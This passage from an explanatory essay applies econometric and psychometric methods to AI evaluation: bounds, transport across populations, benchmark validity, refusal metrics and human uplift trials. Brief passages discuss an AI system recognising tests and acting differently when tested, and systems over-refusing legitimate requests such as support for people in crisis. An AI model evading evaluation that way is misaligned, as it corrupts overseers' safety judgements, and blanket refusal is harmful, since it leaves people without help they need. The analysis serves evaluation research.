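Econometricians have worked out what data can show under weak assumptions, which is usually a range of possible values rather than a single number. Manski (2026) reviews this work, much of it his own, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, call the range the identified set. They explain that a researcher who wants a single number looks for assumptions that will deliver it, while a researcher who accepts a range starts from plausible assumptions and finds out how much they reveal.

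Manski's simplest example is a survey in which some people do not answer, and its arithmetic carries over to AI tests. Suppose that a share *p* of real use resembles the test, and that the system fails in this part at the rate *f* that testers measured. Nobody has measured the rate *u* at which it fails in the remaining share, 1 − *p*. Then

total failure rate = *pf* + (1 − *p*)*u*

The unknown rate *u* must lie between 0 and 1, so

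*pf* ≤ total failure rate ≤ *pf* + (1 − *p*)

As an invented example, suppose 90% of real use is like the test (*p* = 0.9) and the system fails 1% of test items (*f* = 0.01). The total failure rate then lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. The range is ten percentage points wide because the other 10% of real use is unlike the test. Running another million test items would measure *f* more precisely but would not narrow the range. Even if the system never failed a test item, the range would still be 0% to 10%.

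An assumption about *u* narrows the range:

| Assumption about use unlike the test | Range for total failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% to 10.9% |
| Fails at most 20 times as often as on the test | 0.9% to 2.9% |
| Fails at most five times as often | 0.9% to 1.4% |
| Fails at least as often, and at most five times as often | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Fails exactly as often | 1.0% |

The last row corresponds to reporting the test score as if it were the failure rate in use. It gives the most precise answer but requires the strongest assumption. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, called this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that conclusions become harder to believe as researchers assume more. The law does not determine which assumption to choose, but it allows people who disagree about the assumptions to agree on the wider range and see which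 assumption causes the rest of their disagreement.

Test data can never contradict an assumption about *u* alone, because the test would have given the same results whatever *u* was. The data can contradict some other assumptions. In an example from Manski, records show that the probability of survival is 40–70% for one doctor's patients, 20–60% for a second's and 50–100% for a third's. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must be between 50% and 60%, where the three ranges overlap. If the ranges had not overlapped, the assumption that the probability is the same would have been false. An evaluator who assumes that a system fails equally often for several groups of users can check the assumption in the same way.

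Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose the developer in the invented example will release the system only if it fails in less than 0.5% of uses. The whole range lies above that limit, so the developer can reject the system without assuming anything about *u*. If the limit were 12%, the developer could accept the system, also without an assumption. If the limit were 2%, the range would include both acceptable and unacceptable values, so the developer would need an assumption about *u*. Solving the equation for *u* shows that the total stays below 2% as long as the system fails less than 11 times as often in the unmeasured part as on the test. Specialists might agree that the multiple is less than 11 even if they could not agree on its value.

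Bounds are much less helpful for rare and severe harms. Even if the test covered 99.9% of real use and the system never failed on it, the upper bound would be one failure in a thousand uses, which is far too high if a failure could kill many people. Statisticians have had the same problem. Manski reports that William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a cautious analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, but that Cochran later played it down because the possible errors came out too large to be useful. Manski argues that researchers who get a wide range should accept that they know less than they had hoped. That is a fair rule for reporting results, but a developer with a very wide range still has to decide whether to release the system.

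The calculation also assumes that the system fails at the rate *f* in the share of use that looks like the test. A system that can recognise tests might behave differently there too, in which case the share that truly resembles the test would be zero and the range would run from 0% to 100%. Anyone who quotes a narrower range is assuming that the system does not behave this way, or has other evidence, for example from examining its internal computation.

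Manski criticises economists on both sides of the dispute over research design. He argues that researchers who estimate the effect on an unrepresentative group, because they can measure it credibly, have given up relevance to gain certainty. An evaluator who reports only the failure rate on the test, with no range for real use, does something similar. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski makes the same complaint about unearned certainty against users of structural models, who combine very strong assumptions to obtain one estimate and then call the resulting policy optimal. People who build a full risk model of an AI system can meet this objection by reporting how its estimate of expected harm changes under other defensible assumptions.

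### Carrying a result to a different population

Bounds make no use of what is known about how real use differs from the test. If evaluators know the difference, they can sometimes correct for it exactly. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the conditions. In their leading example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can take the effects by age from Los Angeles and average them using New York's age distribution. The formula is

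P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*), summed over all values of *z*

Here *y* is the outcome, *x* the treatment and *z* the age group. P refers to the trial population and P\* to the population of interest. do(*x*) means that someone assigned people the treatment, as in a trial. Their outcomes may differ from those of people who chose it themselves.

The formula could apply to a trial of uplift, in which some participants have an AI system and others do not. In an invented trial of a laboratory task, the AI system raises the success rate by 1 percentage point for novices and by 20 points for people with laboratory training. The averages depend on who takes part:

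| | Novices | Trained people | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 90% | 10% | 2.9 points |
| People who might attempt the task in reality | 30% | 70% | 14.3 points |

A developer who applied the trial's average of 2.9 points to the real population would underestimate the average uplift there by a factor of about five, even though the trial itself was sound.

The corrected figure is valid only if novices and trained people in the trial respond to the AI system in the same way as their counterparts outside it. If the trained participants were students but the trained people outside were experienced professionals, the figure of 20 points might not apply to the professionals. The trial must also have included every group that matters. If it had recruited only novices, the evaluator would have no information from it about trained people and could give only a range.

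The correction can also fail if the evaluators group people by the wrong variable. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a Los Angeles study that recorded people's language skills but not their age. Language skills don't change the treatment's effect, but they are a sign of age, which does change it. If New Yorkers' language skills differ from those of people in Los Angeles, researchers cannot tell from their data whether New Yorkers differ in age or just learn languages earlier. They should use the Los Angeles result unchanged if age is the same in both cities, and correct it if age differs.

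The same problem could arise in the invented trial. Suppose the evaluators recorded only whether each participant held a laboratory certificate, and in the trial every trained person had one and no novice did. In the real population, 70% of people have certificates. If it is also true there that all trained people and no novices have them, 70% of people are trained and the average uplift is 14.3 points. But an online college might have been selling certificates to novices, so that only 10% of the population is trained, the same share as in the trial. The average uplift would then be 2.9 points. Both explanations fit the recorded data, and the evaluators can choose between them only if they know how people come to hold certificates.

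Grouping people by something the treatment changes causes a different error. If evaluators group participants by how much they know at the end of the trial, and the AI system taught them some of it, the formula would weight each group by its share of the real population before anyone has the system. The correct weights are the shares that would exist once people had the system, and finding them requires another estimate of what the system does.

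*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes a general procedure for determining whether a result from one population can be carried over to another. It starts from a diagram of which variables affect which others and where the two populations may differ. If the diagram's assumptions are sufficient, the procedure produces the right formula for carrying the result over. Otherwise, it shows that no such formula exists. But someone has to draw the diagram, and the data often cannot show whether it is correct, as in the certificates example.

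Pearl and Bareinboim also noticed that writers on external validity mostly list threats, or reasons a result might fail to carry over, and rarely state the conditions under which it would. Because listing threats looks careful and stating an assumption invites criticism, researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The same could happen when a safety report warns that test results may not generalise and then relies on them for a release decision. Its readers cannot tell what would have to be true for the decision to be sound.

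Truong and Koyejo apply this theory to benchmarks. In one of their examples, a reasoning benchmark consists of 60% algebra, 20% geometry and 20% combinatorics, while real users ask about the three subjects equally often. The correction gives each algebra item a weight of 5/9 and every other item 5/3. If a system answers 90% of algebra items correctly, 60% of geometry items and 50% of combinatorics items (invented figures), its benchmark score is 76%, but its expected accuracy for real users is about 67%.

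Reweighting old results works only if nothing but the mix of questions changes. If the developer retrains the system or alters its standing instructions, the system may answer the same question differently, and reweighting cannot show how. Evaluators then need new test data or a further assumption about the change. A system that recognises tests is an extreme case, because it answers the same question differently depending on whether someone is testing it.

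### Supporting factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes a related argument about medical and social policy without using formulas. In *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011), she holds, like Deaton, that a randomised trial shows only that a treatment worked for some of the people who took part. She calls this an "it works somewhere" claim. Someone about to adopt the treatment needs evidence for a different claim, "it will work for us". The usual advice is to rely on trials in similar populations, but Cartwright finds this hard to follow. Researchers run trials when they do not know all the factors that matter, so they cannot easily judge which populations are similar.

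Most causes produce their effect only with the help of other conditions, often called supporting factors. A magnet lifts an object only if the object is metal and not too heavy. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, describe two policies that lacked supporting factors they needed. California adopted smaller school classes after they had worked in Tennessee, but it did not have enough adequate teachers or classrooms. A nutrition programme for the mothers of badly nourished children succeeded in Tamil Nadu, India, but failed in Bangladesh. *Making your policy work for you* explains that in Bangladesh men obtained the household's food and, in many extended families, mothers-in-law shared it out. The mothers knew more about nutrition after the programme but had little control over what their children ate.

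A result can sometimes carry over to cases that are not similar to the ones tested. Cartwright points out that the Heimlich manoeuvre clears blocked airways in almost anyone, because it depends on features of the body that nearly everyone shares. But we expect it to work so widely because we understand why it works, and a few trials alone cannot give us that understanding.

Trials of AI uplift also have supporting factors, which may be hard to notice because the organisers provide them to every participant. These may include working equipment, fresh materials and a task already shown to be feasible. If people outside the trial lack these things, the result will overstate the uplift they get. It will understate the uplift if outsiders have advantages that the trial ruled out, such as more time or experienced colleagues.

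Calculating bounds shows how much a missing factor can matter. Suppose, in another invented case, that every trial participant had a working laboratory and the average uplift was 20 points, but only 30% of the people of concern have access to a laboratory. The trial provides no data on the other 70%. Because uplift is a difference between two success rates, their average uplift could in principle be anywhere from −100 to 100 points, which puts the average for the whole population anywhere from −64 to 76. If an evaluator assumes that people without a laboratory gain between 0 and 20 points, the range narrows to 6 to 20. This range is much more useful, and it depends on the modest causal claim that the AI system neither hinders people without a laboratory nor helps them more than it helps people with one.

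Cartwright's approach gives less help with finding the supporting factors. A reviewer on a World Bank blog welcomed one suggestion from its supporters, that planners imagine their policy has failed and work out why. But the reviewer complained that the supporters did not discuss experiments on the mechanism or differences in effect between groups, either of which could show what the factors are. The complaint seems right. In an AI trial, for example, organisers could give full equipment to only half of the participants, chosen at random, to measure how far uplift depends on equipment.

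### One score and two opposite decisions

Two people can accept the same test result and still reach opposite decisions if they hold different causal models. All the numbers in the following case are invented. An AI system answers 90% of the questions correctly on a test of knowledge about a dangerous laboratory procedure. The developer's rule is to add safeguards before release if the system would at least double the probability that an attempt succeeds. Two analysts agree that a person who attempts the procedure must know what to do and must then be able to do it by hand:

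probability of success = probability of knowing how × probability of managing it, for someone who knows how

They also agree that the system adds knowledge and leaves manual skill unchanged. But one believes few people can find the knowledge today, while the other believes most people can find it but almost nobody has the skill.

| | Knowledge is the bottleneck | Skill is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
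| Knows how, without the AI system | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Knows how, with the AI system | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Manages it by hand | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Success without the AI system | 5% | 0.8% |
| Success with the AI system | 30% | 0.9% |
| Increase | Sixfold | About 1.1-fold |

The rule requires safeguards if the first analyst is right but not if the second is. The test cannot show which analyst is right, because it did not measure what people can find without the system or how well they work with their hands. A harder test would not show this either, because even if the system gave everyone complete knowledge, success would rise tenfold in the first model and only 1.25-fold in the second.

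A small experiment on the disputed step could settle the disagreement. The developer could give 20 people complete written instructions for a harmless procedure of similar difficulty and count how many manage it. About ten should succeed if the first analyst is right, and most likely none if the second is. This experiment would be more informative for the decision than thousands of extra test questions, although the result would depend on whether the harmless procedure is as difficult as the dangerous one. The causal models are useful even if nobody trusts their numbers, because they show which measurement would change the decision.

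If no such experiment is possible in time, the developer can still decide without picking one of the models. Manski describes several rules for choosing when the evidence leaves more than one possibility open. He and two colleagues applied one of these rules to climate policy, where researchers cannot establish from past data which of their many models is best.

To apply the rules here, the developer has to put values on the outcomes. Suppose that releasing the AI system without safeguards brings 60 units more benefit than releasing it with them. Suppose also that the harm from extra misuse is proportional to the rise in successful attempts, and comes to 100 units if knowledge is the bottleneck and 0.4 units if skill is. For simplicity, assume that safeguards prevent all of this harm.

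| | Knowledge is the bottleneck | Skill is the bottleneck | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | −40 | 59.6 | −40 | 40 |
| Release with safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59.6 |

Under the maximin rule, a developer chooses the action whose worst result is least bad, which is to release with safeguards. Under the minimax-regret rule, the developer chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is to release without safeguards. Regret is the difference between an action's result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. A developer willing to assign probabilities to the two models can instead compare expected results, and would release without safeguards if the first model's probability is below about 60%. The decision can therefore depend on the choice of rule as well as on the causal model, and no test result can justify one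 rule over another.

Manski also shows that a planner who can treat people differently may reduce the largest regret by dividing the population between two treatments. In this example, about 60% of users would get the system without safeguards. But Manski assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anybody else. Misuse violates this assumption, because a few attackers could do most of the damage and might borrow access from other users. A developer may learn something by releasing a system to some users first, but cannot assume that releasing it to 60% of users carries only 60% of the risk.

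Each of these rules covers only the possibilities that someone has listed. Both analysts assumed that the system leaves manual skill unchanged. If it could coach people through the procedure, for example by commenting on photographs of their results, it might raise their probability of managing it from 0.01 to 0.1. In the second analyst's model, success would then rise more than elevenfold, from 0.8% to 9%, while the score on the knowledge test would still be 90%.

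## Reviews of what AI benchmarks measure

The two analysts in the last example agreed that a system which answers 90% of the test questions knows the procedure. Even this is an inference, because the system may have seen the questions in training or found the right options by elimination. Several reviews from 2025 and 2026 examine how well AI benchmarks support this first step, the inference from a score to a system's capability or safety. Much of their method comes from psychology, where researchers have long tried to measure attributes they can't observe directly.

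### Construct validity in psychology

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out how to judge a test when there is no accepted standard to compare it with. They called the attribute that such a test is meant to measure, such as anxiety, a construct. A researcher cannot check an anxiety questionnaire against a direct reading of anxiety, but a theory of anxiety implies that scores should rise before an examination and fall after a sedative. Each prediction that comes true supports the questionnaire and the theory together. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the questionnaire, the theory or the way the researcher ran the study.

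Samuel Messick later treated validity as a judgement about what people conclude from scores and how they use them. In his view, the same test can be valid for one use and invalid for another. He also described two common faults. A test may leave out part of the construct, as a hacking test does if it contains only short puzzles. Its scores may also depend on something outside the construct, as when a system solves a problem but loses the mark for putting the answer in the wrong format.

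Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a narrower definition in 2004, under which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. By that definition, saying that a benchmark measures a capability is a causal claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the broader view of validity to AI. Professional bodies for educational and psychological testing also endorse that view.

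### Which claims a score can support

In 2025, Hanna Wallach and colleagues applied a scheme from political science to AI evaluation. Robert Adcock and David Collier had devised the scheme for concepts that people define in many ways, such as democracy. It has four levels, shown here with an invented example.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept, with all its loose meanings | Harmful medical advice |
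| Systematised concept, with an explicit definition | Advice that would make injury more likely if a patient followed it |
| Measurement instrument | 500 patients' questions and a marking guide for graders |
| Measurements | Graders mark 15 of the 500 answers as harmful, or 3% |

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI evaluators often go from the first level to the third without writing down a definition. Readers who dispute the 3% then cannot tell what they disagree about. One reader may think that needlessly frightening advice also counts as harmful, while another accepts the definition but thinks the graders missed some errors. More careful grading would help only with the second objection.

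Salaudeen and colleagues start from an existing score and ask which claims it can support. They distinguish criteria, which people can measure directly, from constructs, which people can only measure indirectly. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might claim that it can also answer the linear algebra questions in a certain textbook, which is a claim about a criterion, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as human experts do, which is a claim about a construct. The second claim is much further from the measurement and needs more evidence. For example, the scores should agree with other measures of mathematical reasoning, and agree less well with measures of something else, such as memory.

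Salaudeen and colleagues consider the textbook claim reasonable because Olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. That is doubtful, as the competition is for school pupils and its problems don't require university mathematics. Anyone could easily discover the mistake by giving the system the textbook questions, but there is no such simple check for the claim about expert reasoning.

A benchmark that measures a construct badly may still support a narrower claim, and Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding its results. A developer might justifiably claim that a system refused 98% of a particular set of requests, but not that the system is safe. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends that readers of AI safety evaluations ask what was measured and what claims that supports, as biologists do with each other's papers. In her example, a paper reports that a treatment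 suppresses the production of a protein, based on evidence that treated cells contain less of it. Cells would also contain less of it if they broke the protein down faster.

### What the reviews counted

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that present benchmarks for language models, annotating each in depth. The articles came from the proceedings of leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. According to the summary in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026), nearly half of the benchmarks concern something whose definition is contested or missing, more than a quarter use test items chosen partly for convenience, and fewer than one in six include any statistical test to support comparisons between systems.

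The lack of statistical tests matters even if a benchmark measures the right thing. Suppose one system gets 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions and another gets 76%. If their errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, so the second system may be just as capable.

Safety benchmarks have further problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They included any benchmark that serves to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and recorded which risks each one covers, how it quantifies them and how it connects its scores to the real world.

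| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system on fixed data | 186 | 89% |
| Cover only risks and triggers defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Report mainly or only the proportion of passes or failures | 166 | 79% |
| Use single, isolated exchanges with the system | 143 | 68% |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
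| Document their blind spots | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish degrees of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for those degrees | 14 | 7% |

Of the 40 benchmarks that go beyond predefined risks, 33 search for new examples of a kind of failure that researchers already expect, and only two look for failures that nobody anticipated. Of all 210 benchmarks, 94% come with some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but mostly as a disclaimer. Pearl and Bareinboim noticed a similar habit of listing threats to a conclusion without stating what would make it valid.

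Yu and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses to chains of proxies. A benchmark's makers first replace an abstract idea such as safety with a set of prompts or scenarios, then replace the system's behaviour in those scenarios with a number. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to the harm users experience.

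Information can be lost at each replacement. In one study they cite, prompts with the single label "violent wrongdoing" included both operational planning and fictional role-play. Suppose a benchmark has 10 planning prompts and 90 role-play prompts. A system that helps with all 10 plans and refuses all the role-play fails on 10% of prompts. A system that refuses every plan and complies with 10 of the role-play prompts gets the same score, even though it doesn't help anyone plan violence.

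These reviews show that the makers of most benchmarks have given little evidence of validity, but not that the scores are wrong. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as trends rather than precise measurements because people coded the benchmarks by hand. The features in the table also differ in seriousness. Fixed data, for example, make it easier for developers to train for the test but allow a fair comparison between systems. The counts give equal weight to every benchmark, whether developers rely on it for release decisions or hardly anyone has used it.

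### Why refusal rates are a poor measure of safety

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to test whether its own and other companies' models are safe. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. Under its recommendations, an evaluation should consider whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

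A test cannot measure everything the definition requires. Whether a response makes harm more likely depends on who reads it and what they would have done with a different response. The test records only the response, so the people who write the marking guide have to supply the causal judgement. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic wants specialists such as psychologists and biologists to help design evaluations, and the need for this judgement may be why.

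A common shortcut is to count how often a system refuses. Suppose a test contains 100 messages about self-harm, 90 from people who need support and 10 from people asking for methods (invented figures). A system that refuses them all has a refusal rate of 100%, while one that withholds the methods and responds well to everyone else has a rate of 10%, although it is plainly the better system. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's view that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that could do damage.

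Anthropic recommends measuring two error rates, one for complying with harmful requests and one for refusing harmless ones. In the example, both systems comply with none of the harmful requests, but the first refuses all 90 harmless requests and the second refuses none. The two rates are a large improvement on a single refusal rate, but they do not show whether the second system's answers to those 90 requests were good.

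Graders' judgments of response quality need validation too. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers, in which an AI grader rated the responses on qualities such as empathy and responsiveness. The grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that AI graders may miss harmful information and rate longer answers more highly. For instance, a grader may pass a dangerous response because it includes a warning.

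Tests that use single questions also miss harm that develops over a conversation. In one of Anthropic's simulations, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look innocent, but the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people. Anthropic fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point, so scores depend on the length of the conversation. A model that handles each message correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, would fail about 10% of conversations with five messages and about 18% of those with ten.

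Anthropic also asks evaluators to distinguish observational tests, which describe how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether an intervention changed its behaviour. A causal test could show that new safety training reduced harmful answers, but not that it reduced harm. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already described many existing evaluation suites as limited indicators of capability or safety.

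### The theory of capability behind a score

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference in 2026, argue that a score is never a direct measurement of capability. Anyone who treats it as one has already assumed a theory of what it means to be capable. They find that most AI benchmarks rely, without saying so, on classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century:

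observed score = true score + random error

The error must average zero and be unrelated to the true score. The errors will then cancel when an evaluator averages over many questions.

This assumption often fails for AI systems, because their answers can change systematically with a question's wording or layout, the preceding conversation or the technical settings. Suppose a system would answer 80% of questions correctly across all the ways people might naturally phrase them, but the phrasing a benchmark's makers prefer lowers its score by 10 points. It will score about 70%, however many questions the makers add in that style. Evaluators can reword each question several times, but they still have to assume their rewordings represent what users would write.

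Jo and Wilson then show how the estimate depends on the theory. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question, and analysed the same answers under four theories. Two of the theories explain performance by separate skills. The first could explain poor answers on a film-recommendation task only by a lack of social reasoning. The second added world knowledge as a skill, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher, because the models did better on a sarcasm task and many of the film errors could be explained by a lack of world knowledge.

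In a simplified example with invented numbers, a system answers 80% of the sarcasm questions and 40% of the film questions correctly.

| Theory | Social reasoning | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks need only social reasoning | 60% (the average of 80% and 40%) | Not in the theory |
| Film questions also need world knowledge | 80% | 50% (because 80% × 50% = 40%) |

The answers are the same in both rows, but a developer worried about manipulation would view the system differently under each theory, because social reasoning might matter for manipulation. A separate test of film knowledge would distinguish the two theories.

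Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean and which sources of variation they held fixed, and to check whether the result holds under other plausible theories. They don't claim that one theory is best. The check is close to what Leamer did with the data on executions and murder, and like his bounds, it is informative only if the alternative theories are plausible.

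Voudouris and colleagues make a stronger demand. They regard capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. Likewise, a capability concerns how a system's success would change with task difficulty, and a propensity concerns how its behaviour would change with incentives. An average score describes neither relation. In the invented case below, two systems take the same arithmetic test.

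| Digits in each number | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 65% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 6 | 50% | 62% |
| 8 | 10% | 60% |
| Average | 62.5% | 62.5% |

With ten digits, system A would probably fail almost every time, while system B might still be right more than half the time. Someone who knew only the averages could not predict this. Similarly, if a hacking test varied the number of linked steps instead of digits, the averages would not show which system was more likely to complete a long attack.

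To measure a capability in this way, evaluators must form a hypothesis about which feature of a task makes it difficult. They then measure that feature independently of how systems perform, vary it, and record how the success rate changes. The hypothesis is causal, but it need not explain how the system works internally. An engineer can find the force that breaks a glass without a theory of its molecules. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes tasks hard for AI systems, but they reply that early thermometer makers made progress despite mistaken theories of heat.

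They also criticise a popular alternative to averages, item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. A system that gets 73% on easy questions therefore receives a lower ability estimate than one that gets 73% on hard ones. But in most AI studies a question counts as hard only because many systems failed it, so the analysis does not show what made it hard or how to write another like it.

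Voudouris and colleagues also object that a system's estimated ability shifts when researchers add other systems to the analysis. This objection seems too strong where the theory fits the data well, because only the zero point should then move, and the gap between two systems should stay the same. The objection does hold where different questions are hard for different systems, since the theory then fits badly.

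Interpreting a score also requires knowing whether it belongs to the underlying model, the model with its safety filters, or the finished product with search and other tools, because these may have quite different capabilities. Anka Reuel, who worked on *Measurement to Meaning*, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening an evaluation from a model to a system and then to several interacting systems adds sources of variation to the result.

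### Prediction without a settled theory

Some evaluators doubt that they need a theory of capability. If systems with higher scores cause fewer incidents in use, the score is useful whatever it measures. Psychologists call this predictive validity, and testing for it requires only a record of scores and later outcomes. Some evidence suggests that AI benchmarks have it. Salaudeen and colleagues report that training methods which improve results on several benchmarks also tend to improve results on new tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that did better on an evaluation tended to do better in production.

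An example from Voudouris and colleagues supports this view better than they intended. They imagine people who have no theory of heat and judge how hot a cup of tea is by eight crude signs, such as whether a piece of chocolate melts in it or somebody flinches. Five signs are positive, so these people report the tea's temperature as "62.5%". Voudouris and colleagues are right that this does not measure temperature. But if drinkers had burned their mouths whenever six or more signs were positive, a count that high would be a good reason to wait before drinking.

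Jo and Wilson accept that success in real use is the final test. They reply that a theory of capability helps evaluators understand what a score predicts and where it may fail. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only that different theories give different estimates. It does not show that any of them predicts real outcomes better than a simple average would.

The stronger reason for wanting a theory is that a predictive record can go out of date, because it is a guide only to cases like those already in it, as with Marschak's tax. The tea drinkers' rule would fail if someone replaced the chocolate with a kind that melts in the hand. A refusal rate might predict safe behaviour among models that nobody had trained to refuse, but stop predicting it once developers began training for high refusal rates.

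Evaluators have no past cases of the most severe risks, such as AI-assisted pandemics, to compare scores with, and they cannot ethically have a system design a working virus to see whether it succeeds. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks that share the relevant features with the dangerous one and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. The extrapolation depends on choosing the right features. For example, if evaluators use success on harmless procedures of 5, 10 and 20 steps to predict success on a dangerous one of 40, they are assuming that the number of steps is what makes the dangerous procedure hard.

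## Experiments with human participants

Researchers can measure uplift directly, rather than infer it from test scores, by running a trial that randomly assigns participants to work with or without access to the AI system. Judging harm from the result still requires some theory, because a trial covers only part of the path from access to harm.

### What a trial of access identifies

A trial identifies the average effect of access for the people who took part, the tasks they attempted and the systems they had. This can be smaller than the effect of use. Suppose access raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, but only half of those given access open the system. If access does nothing for the rest, the average effect on those who use it is 20 points, and a determined attacker would presumably use it.

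The average effect also doesn't show who gained. If 5 people in 100 succeed in each group, the system may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have helped five people succeed who would otherwise have failed and misled five who would have succeeded. The trial results can't show which happened, because nobody attempts the tasks for the first time both with and without the system.

Of the four factors in the formula for expected harm, a trial mainly helps estimate the probability that an attempt succeeds. Organisers recruit and pay the participants, so they learn nothing about how many people would try unprompted, or how often. Applying the result to a different population requires the kind of correction described earlier for Los Angeles and New York.

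A third group of results, from the AI system working alone, would show whether participants did more than pass on its output. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend this design and express uplift as a ratio:

*U* = performance with the AI system ÷ performance without it

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If only people with the system succeed, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, this sign could easily be false. If only one person in two equal groups succeeds, that person has a 50% chance of being in the AI group even if the system has no effect.

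Most of the nine public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed asked participants for answers or plans. People drafting plans to acquire biological weapons scored 2.5 times as high with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as without it. In an OpenAI study, where 100 people did research tasks related to biological threats, the ratio was only 1.15. In a study of 15 teams planning attacks, it was 0.94. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. Vaccaro and colleagues say that such studies often have too few participants or lack a proper comparison group. A good score for a plan also does not show that its author could carry it out.

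### Novices in a physical laboratory

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks using harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They switched off the models' safety classifiers, which might have blocked answers. Participants could not ask other people for help, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

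The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance: completion of three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among people with full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a fall in the success rate to about a quarter or a rise to more than two and a half times. Only the result in the last row is statistically significant, and it is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysis excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions after the groups were formed. The researchers also made several comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

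Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model that pools the results of all five. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit was about 86%. Participants with AI also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached that step.

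Hong and colleagues note that leading models of that time outperformed experts on written benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, and they chose the models for the trial partly on those results. They suggest two explanations for the gap between the benchmark scores and the trial results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also not have used the models' full capabilities. For instance, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better on the cell-culture task, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

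Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI lowered their estimate of how much it had helped them, while people without it raised their estimate of how much it would have helped.

### What the laboratory result rules out

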